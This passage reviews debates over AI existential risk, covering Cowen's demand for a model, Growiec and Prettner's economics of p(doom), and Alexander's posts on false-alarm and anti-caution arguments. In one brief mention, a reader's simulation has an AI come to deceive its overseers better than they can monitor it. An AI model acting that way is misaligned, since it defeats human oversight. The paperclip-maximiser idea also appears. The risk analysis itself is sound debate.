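Cowen also wanted the people who worry about AI to consider more kinds of argument. He thought the signers of the pause letter were intellectually narrow, and asked where the clergy, politicians and historians were. He compared them to public health authorities during the pandemic, who had expertise but didn't understand well how a society fits together. He somewhat overstated how narrow the group was, since the historian Yuval Noah Harari and the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang had both signed. A broader group would probably have known more about how governments and voters react to a pause, but it is less clear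 that clergy or historians could predict how a very capable AI would behave.

The best example of what Cowen meant by historical reasoning is his response, in the same post, to Yudkowsky's call for airstrikes on "rogue data centers". Cowen asked whether this would really lower existential risk, and whether it would include data centres in Beijing and Tel Aviv. He thought history suggests that when an abstract argument few people accept keeps leading to violence, its supporters should re-examine their method and premises. This is a sensible reason to distrust a long chain of reasoning, but it counts mainly against Yudkowsky's remedy, since plenty of people reject airstrikes and still think AI is dangerous. Alexander dismissed the subject, saying he had already answered Cowen if the point was that history had restarted and so he had to "agree to random terrible things".

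Mowshowitz thought the two men were failing to communicate because each relied on a body of work the other didn't use. Alexander drew on years of posts on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and his own blogs. Cowen drew on his book *Stubborn Attachments*, where he argues for economic growth, along with work from many other fields and his knowledge of how people in Washington think. Mowshowitz sympathized more with Alexander, because the views of officials have little bearing on what a highly capable AI would do.

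Mowshowitz's main objection is that Cowen's essay seems to presume that most futures will work out and that catastrophe needs a special chain of events. He argues that the Earth suits people because human intelligence has shaped it without a rival, so once something more intelligent does the shaping, a good outcome needs a special explanation. Radical agnosticism gives no reason to prefer Cowen's default assumption to Mowshowitz's.

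### The demand for a model

Cowen discussed AI with Russ Roberts, the host of the economics podcast EconTalk, in May 2023. According to the episode description, which Cowen (2023) reproduced in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, he argued that people worried about AI need a more convincing case and are too willing to empower the state against an uncertain risk. On the podcast, he said that people who fear Covid or climate change can point to models whose assumptions others can examine and whose results they can test against data. In about twenty years of serious discussion, he said, nobody had produced a single such model of existential risk from AI.

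Some listeners took this as a challenge. *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk* links to a prediction market on whether Cowen would publicly accept that somebody had built such a model by 15 October 2023.

Cowen's demand for a model is hard to reconcile with his essay's claim that nobody can foresee the long-run effects of AI. If that claim is right, nobody can build a model that forecasts those effects reliably, so he was asking for something he thought impossible. One respondent imagined trying to show, ten million years ago, that the descendants of chimpanzees would threaten those of ground sloths. The two animals lived on different continents, a sloth could crush a chimpanzee, and no trend in the data would have pointed to the threat.

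Other respondents pointed to existing models, including Ajeya Cotra's forecast of when transformative AI will arrive and Tom Davidson's model of how quickly it will take off. These models deal with speed, not the danger Cowen had asked about. One reader built a small simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once AI becomes better at deceiving people than they are at overseeing it. The reader said Cowen agreed that the simulation was cool but not actual evidence.

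The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) later produced a much fuller model in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They imagine a benevolent planner deciding whether to develop AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. If the AI's goals match human flourishing, the economy could eventually grow as fast as computing hardware, which has historically grown 20 to 30 per cent a year. If they don't, everyone may die, at once or later. The model shows how much extinction risk the planner would accept in exchange for the growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid that risk.

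The acceptable risk depends heavily on whether people ever run out of things worth buying. In a much simpler version of the problem, let extinction be worth 0, life without such AI 1, and life with abundance *V*. The gamble is worth taking if (1 − *p*)*V* is greater than 1, where *p* is the chance of extinction, so the highest acceptable risk is 1 − 1/*V*. If even unlimited wealth could make life only 10 per cent better, the planner should accept a risk of about 9 per cent at most. If wealth could make life ten times as good, he should accept a risk of up to 90 per cent.

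Growiec and Prettner think it realistic that the benefits of wealth have a limit, and their planner is far more cautious than this example suggests. In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis (2025) reported from the first version of their paper that the planner would accept an extinction risk of less than one in 100,000. Even a planner who worried much less about risk would give up over 90 per cent of consumption to prevent extinction.

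Pethokoukis, who writes a pro-growth newsletter, objected that these results depend entirely on assumptions nobody can prove. He also thought the economists gave too little weight to pandemics, asteroids and other dangers that AI might help to prevent, a benefit Cowen had mentioned in his essay. The bigger gap for Cowen is that the economists don't provide the evidence he wanted that the danger is real. They take their estimates of the chance of doom, which range from 0 to almost 100 per cent, from other people, and work out what it would be worth paying if the danger were real. But their result counts against his essay, because a risk can be very distant and still be far above one in 100,000.

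A better model might not have persuaded Cowen. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he didn't accept the economist Chad Jones's growth model, because it relied far too heavily on a single factor, population. This is consistent with his earlier request, which was for models whose assumptions people could argue about. He never promised to believe them.

Cowen's view of the danger has changed little. The Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him saying he has "never been convinced" that AI will destroy the world or turn people into paper clips. (The paper clips come from a thought experiment about an AI that uses all the matter it can find to pursue a trivial goal.) In 2026 he and hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures signed a statement, discussed on a Cato Institute podcast, that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years. He also still thinks such AI is coming anyway.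 That summer he wrote in The Free Press that "the logic of artificial intelligence" would do more than anything else to set the pace.

Cowen had recommended radical agnosticism, but he has become more willing to make forecasts about the economy. New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) includes a summary of a talk in which he makes the fairly specific prediction that human bottlenecks will hold growth to about 2.5 per cent a year, up from 2. That is about a tenth of the rate that Growiec and Prettner consider possible.

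By September 2026 Cowen was challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that investors could use. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that the investment advice he had received from them was mostly optimistic, such as "buy Nvidia", and had paid off well. He expected Cowen to find this unsatisfactory. But nobody can collect on a bet that everyone will die, and people who expect AI to become dangerously powerful will usually expect chip makers to prosper first. The profits from their advice suggest that they were right about how fast AI would advance, but Cowen never doubted them on that point.

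## The 2024 post: do past false alarms show that AI is safe?

Cowen took his examples from world-changing inventions such as fire and the printing press, but other AI risk skeptics pointed to coffee. In April 2024, Alexander published *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* on Astral Codex Ten in response to a Twitter thread about kings and queens who had feared that coffee houses would foster revolution. He said the whole thread amounted to the argument that people used to worry about coffee, coffee turned out to be safe, and so AI will be safe too.

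Alexander had heard the same argument many times, usually with overpopulation or global cooling in place of coffee. He always answered that people had also worried about things that did happen, and asked how anyone knew that AI wasn't more like those. This always seemed to surprise the people making the argument. Some of them were very clever, and he called their existence "a genuine philosophical mystery".

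Alexander illustrated his objection by replacing coffee with halibut. In his version, someone once wrongly thought that halibut weren't fish, so AI must also be a kind of fish. Nobody would accept this argument, and he couldn't see why the one about coffee was more believable.

The parody is a little unfair. The fears about coffee and AI are both alarms, so if most alarms are false, that is some evidence about the next one. The classification of halibut is irrelevant to AI on any assumption. But Alexander is right that one case can't show what happens in most cases.

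Alexander briefly considered and rejected two versions of the argument. The first is that most technologies don't go wrong, but people who meant that wouldn't bring up overpopulation, which isn't a technology. The second is that prophets of doom have a terrible record because the world is still here. But the people who feared overpopulation and global cooling expected many deaths, not the end of humanity, and mass deaths do happen, as in the Black Death and the Second World War.

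### Rutherford and the chain reaction

Alexander then asked whether he had ever been this stupid himself, and remembered a story from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who thinks advanced AI is dangerous. Russell had pointed out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard discovered how one could work. Alexander had taken this as a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. But this is the same kind of argument as the coffee one, that people were wrong about one thing and so may be wrong about another.

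He first considered whether both stories are meant to teach humility by showing that confident people are sometimes wrong. That lesson gives neither side much support, because one counterexample refutes only people who claim to be absolutely certain, and few do. Someone who expects to lose the lottery has no reason to become humbler on hearing that somebody else won. Beyond that, Alexander suspected that the debate turns back into the one over the Safe Uncertainty Fallacy.

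The stories do differ in how strong a claim they are used to support. Russell needed to show only that superintelligence might be possible, and a single expert's mistake gives that some support. In Alexander's account, the coffee thread's author concluded that AI will be safe. He would have been right to conclude only that people who fear AI might be wrong, but hardly anyone disputes that.

### Remembered panics

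A single story can also remind people of similar ones. The Rutherford story may remind them of the experts who ruled out heavier-than-air flying machines, and the coffee story may remind them of the panics over marijuana and violent video games. A speaker who mentions coffee is then relying on memories of many such panics.

Alexander objects that people can also remember cases in which they worried too little. Tobacco killed a great many people before the public took its dangers seriously, and lead in petrol poisoned children. People were also slow to worry about OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the growing tension in Europe before 1914. To argue from past false alarms, a sceptic would have to show that they are more common than failures to worry. Alexander thinks nobody has shown this, and perhaps nobody could, though he admits on Astral Codex Ten that requiring it would eliminate over 90 per cent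 of discourse. Appealing to a bias towards panic doesn't help, because people may equally have a bias towards ignoring whatever is frightening or expensive to fix.

People have already raised the alarm about AI, so the useful figure is the share of past alarms that came true, which isn't quite the comparison he asks for. Disasters that nobody saw coming don't count towards that share, so tobacco and leaded petrol count only because some people warned about them and others ignored the warnings.

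One reader thought that unforeseen disasters help the sceptics. The reader took the sceptics' point to be that clever people can't predict anything, which only a long record of accurate predictions would refute. This argument is close to Cowen's radical agnosticism and is no better a reason to expect AI to be safe.

### Evidence that somebody went looking for

Alexander's last attempt begins with a general puzzle about evidence. Suppose somebody argues that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has very good tanks. This proves nothing by itself, since Ukraine may be better at other things. But any case for a Russian victory has to be built from facts like this one, so each must count for something. So a writer can reasonably publish an article about the tanks and let readers combine it with everything else they know. Perhaps the people who bring up coffee are also offering one piece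 of evidence among many.

He answers that it depends on how the speaker found the fact. If war has a hundred aspects as important as tanks, each of two evenly matched armies will be better at some of them. A speaker who went looking for a Russian advantage was bound to find one, so his audience learns almost nothing from it. If he picked an aspect at random and Russia happened to be better at it, the audience learns a little.

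As an invented example, suppose that either 90 per cent or 50 per cent of past alarms were false, and that the two figures seem equally likely. Somebody draws one alarm at random and finds that it was false. That result is 1.8 times as likely if the 90 per cent figure is right (0.9 ÷ 0.5), so the probability of that figure rises from 50 to about 64 per cent. If they instead search through a hundred alarms for a false one, they are practically certain to succeed whichever figure is right, so finding one is not evidence for either figure. Nine false alarms in ten random draws would be much stronger evidence than one false alarm in a single draw, because that result is about 40 times as likely under the 90 per cent figure as under the 50 per cent figure.

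Even then, one alarm in ten would be true, so the alarm about AI would have a 10 per cent chance of being justified before anyone had looked at AI itself. A sceptic could fairly reply that most true alarms were about something much smaller than extinction, so the chance of extinction should be lower.

A fair survey would therefore have to record how much harm each alarm predicted as well as whether it came true. It would also have to choose the alarms without regard to how they ended, perhaps by taking every warning printed in certain newspapers in certain years. Alarms that led people to act would be especially hard to score. A reader of Astral Codex Ten pointed out that some people now cite the ozone hole and the Y2K computer bug as false alarms, although people had acted on experts' warnings about both. But another reader had expected serious damage from Y2K because roughly half of small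 businesses did nothing to prepare, and still didn't know why so little had gone wrong.

Coffee would be hard to score too, because it could count as one true alarm, one false alarm or one of each. Alexander adds in a footnote that the kings and queens were right, since people who organised in coffee houses contributed to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. Rotondi recounts that the Ottoman sultan Murad IV allegedly beheaded coffee drinkers himself. Murad had good reason to be nervous, since janissaries, soldiers known to frequent cafes, had killed his brother and uncle. *Wake Up, It's Time for Change* also gives the coffee house a crucial role in the revolution of 1789, but it describes another alarm as well, a 1674 pamphlet in which a group of women blamed coffee for a decay of "true Old English Vigour".

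Alexander ends the post still not knowing what people who use the argument are thinking. The best he can say is that his own side sometimes does something similar, and he asks readers to tell him when they catch him doing it. He is a little nervous about this, because Douglas Adams once said that if anyone ever understood the universe, something even more incomprehensible would replace it, and Alexander fears the same may be true of his opponents.

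### What readers thought the argument was

Many readers thought they could explain the argument to Alexander. One suggested on Astral Codex Ten that it gives a starting estimate. People have made dire predictions about almost every new technology, from fast trains to video games, and nearly all were mostly or completely wrong. So before looking at the evidence, a person should assume that AI almost certainly won't kill everyone. The reader added that this is no excuse for ignoring the evidence afterwards.

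This is a reasonable starting point, but it settles less than it seems to. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one such alarm in a hundred comes true, and that the evidence about AI is ten times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The chance of danger then rises from 1 per cent to about 9. The dispute is about whether "ten times" is too high or too low, and the false alarm over coffee doesn't help answer that.

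Other readers disputed the starting estimate. One noted that an accurate prediction of a century of deaths from cigarettes and cars would have been in the millions. Another thought new technology was the wrong comparison, since all the earlier examples were tools under human control, while AGI would be a rival that competes with people for resources. This is another case of reference class tennis. A third observed that the loudest alarm about past technologies usually came from people who had nothing to do with them, while the builders were dismissive, but that with AI the builders are often afraid. This reader said the pattern shows only that AI is different, which is about right, because builders know more about the technology but may also overrate its importance.

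Some readers wanted the people who fear AI to carry the burden of proof. The reader who had proposed the starting estimate was reluctant to go that far. In a British civil trial, a claim succeeds only if it is more likely than not, so a 49 per cent chance of catastrophe would fall short, and he wouldn't be comfortable with life going on as normal at that risk. Another reader would have accepted proof of a 5 per cent chance, but complained that he had seen only conjecture and "zero proof of AGI being possible". Somebody answered that humans are the proof, since they are generally intelligent and evolved through small improvements to animals that weren't.

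That doubt about AGI looks weaker now than when it was raised. One sceptic asked what evidence could show that a mind far beyond human understanding exists. The reply was that if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and designed a fusion reactor, people could see that it was very intelligent without understanding how it worked. The hundreds of open mathematical problems that Todd credits AI with solving are evidence of the same kind.

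A courtroom is a poor analogy in any case, because a court applies one standard of proof to the whole verdict. Governments can require different amounts of evidence for different measures. They might require very little before testing a new model for dangerous abilities, and a great deal before banning AI research worldwide.

Perhaps the best defence of the false-alarm argument came from a reader who called it "a social argument". He thought people use it against the claim that AI must be dangerous because important people say so. Someone who can't judge the technical case hears that Geoffrey Hinton, a very respected AI researcher, is worried, and becomes much more worried too. Then they learn that authoritative people have feared all sorts of harmless things, and they go most of the way back to their original view. This also explains the appeal of the Rutherford story, which the reader had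 often told to people who said that AGI must be far away because experts thought so.

How far the worried man should go back depends on how often experts raise false alarms. If they warn about 90 per cent of real dangers and 10 per cent of harmless things, a warning multiplies the odds of danger by nine. If they warn about 45 per cent of harmless things, it only doubles them. A good survey could help him choose between these figures, but a single story about coffee can't. The thread was also an odd choice because, as another reader noticed, it blamed kings, queens and alcohol sellers instead of experts. And the argument shouldn't reassure people who have their own technical reasons to fear AI.

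A reader of Astral Codex Ten made a related defence by using Alexander's own writing against him. Alexander had once described reading the pseudohistorian Immanuel Velikovsky and finding him obviously correct, then finding the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the rebuttals to the rebuttals. The reader felt the same way about AI. Faced with two long and convincing arguments for opposite conclusions, he knew there was a mistake somewhere but couldn't find it. So he relied on what he did know, that countless people had predicted the end of the world and been wrong. He said the coffee argument was this reasoning shortened to a sentence or two.

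This is a respectable reason for a layman to stay calm, and it resembles Cowen's distrust of nine-part arguments. It is much less useful to a government, which can pay people to look for the mistake.

The coffee argument would be stronger if the people who feared coffee and the people who fear AI had made the same mistake. One reader claimed that this was what sceptics really meant, and somebody asked him what the mistake was. Another reader answered with the example of video games. In the 1980s and 1990s, people told a convincing story about how violent games would desensitise children to violence, but they hadn't tested it, and children turned out to be good at telling games from reality. He thought the story about AI was equally convincing and equally untested. A critic objected that one way to test it is to develop the AI and see how capable it becomes, which is what people are afraid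 of. But the video-game version is a real argument that doesn't depend on the coffee comparison, and it gives the two sides something to investigate.

### Warnings that come too early

Alexander returned to false alarms later that year, this time about AI itself. In *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, an Astral Codex Ten post released as a recording on 5 December (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024), he imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. His doctor warns him that 100 milligrams may not be safe. The patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns him against going any higher, but he survives 250 milligrams and then 500. By now he thinks the doctor is a fraud, so he takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

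The doctor said that some dose would be dangerous and that nobody knew which, which was true throughout, and she never predicted that 250 milligrams would kill him. Alexander thinks critics of SB 1047 reasoned like the patient. He says this California bill would have required exhaustive safety tests for AI models slightly bigger than the biggest then in existence. The critics said that the people worried about these models had earlier worried about models a hundred times smaller, and then ten times smaller, and that both had been safe.

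Alexander had made this mistake himself. Republicans had called Joe Biden demented in 2020 and again in 2022, and each time Biden performed well enough in public to prove them wrong, so Alexander ignored them in 2024. But he puts an old man's chance of developing dementia at about 4 per cent a year. After two years without checking, there was about an 8 per cent chance that Biden had developed it, however dishonest the earlier accusations were.

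Safe outcomes are some evidence of safety, and Alexander shows how much with an example about Vladimir Putin. Under one theory, there is a 2 per cent chance that Putin will use a tactical nuclear weapon each time America sends Ukraine a new kind of weapon; under another, there is no chance. Somebody who starts with even odds and sees three new weapons arrive without a nuclear attack should lower the probability of the first theory only to 48.5 per cent, because three safe outcomes were 94 per cent likely (0.98³) even if that theory was true. After fifty safe deliveries, the same calculation would give about 27 per cent.

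Alexander contrasts this with Penny Panic, who says before every election that the Republicans will set up a dictatorship if they win. Suppose she puts the chance at 90 per cent, her friend puts it at almost zero, and a listener who trusts them equally settles on 45 per cent. If the Republicans win three times and democracy survives, the listener's estimate should fall to 0.09 per cent. Alexander says Penny's case also differs from the doctor's because a drug gets more dangerous as the dose rises, while nothing makes a dictatorship more likely at each election. That difference affects what to expect next, but by his own calculation, how much credibility a forecaster loses depends on how high a probability she gave. Anyone who says the next AI model will probably kill everyone, and is wrong, should lose credibility as fast as Penny does, even though AI keeps getting more powerful.

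Readers of Astral Codex Ten saw a larger problem with the drug analogy. The doctor is right because every drug is toxic at some dose, and one reader complained that Alexander had assumed the same about AI. Alexander does defend the assumption by arguing that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems or help terrorists in 2500. That is hard to deny, but it supports only the claim that AI will become dangerous in the way that many powerful technologies are. The analogy can't settle whether AI will ever be able and inclined to kill everyone, which is the point in dispute.

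Another reader asked when a person who wrongly believes that something is inevitable should give up. Somebody replied with the example of a person who is 99 per cent sure that an event will happen within the next 1,000 days and thinks each day equally likely. One day without the event should hardly change that person's mind, but after 990 such days they should be only about 50 per cent sure. Another reply, apparently Alexander's, used Fidel Castro as an example. If Castro had lived to 110, people should barely have begun to suspect that he was immortal, but at 150 they would have had to consider it.

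Both answers depend on knowing roughly when the event is due. Life insurers have tables of death rates for people like Castro, but, as a reader pointed out, there is no such table for AI. It isn't even obvious whether to measure progress towards the danger in years, computing power or training data. Without some limit stated in advance, a person could keep warning about the next model without ever having to admit a mistake. People who fear AI could avoid this by saying how much risk they see in each new generation and how capable a safe AI would have to be before they changed their minds.

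Sceptics also need to show that past warnings were as definite as they suggest. One reader asked for a link to a single failed prediction about the dangers of AI. A possible example had come up in the earlier discussion on Astral Codex Ten. In 2019 OpenAI said that its language model GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, and by 2024 anyone could download far more capable models. This is fair evidence that OpenAI was too cautious about GPT-2, but little evidence against people who feared systems that didn't yet exist.

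The drug comparison also leaves out what people might learn from weaker AIs. A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that many well-meaning people with good AI could probably stop one bad actor whose AI used ten times as much computing power, provided they had practised on weaker opponents first. Somebody objected that a tenfold gap may be larger than the one between humans and monkeys, and that the defenders' AIs might be untrustworthy or busy fighting one another. But the idea fits Alexander's hope that each generation of AI will help to make the next one safe. A run of safe models is more reassuring than a run of safe doses, but only if people use each model to prepare for the next.
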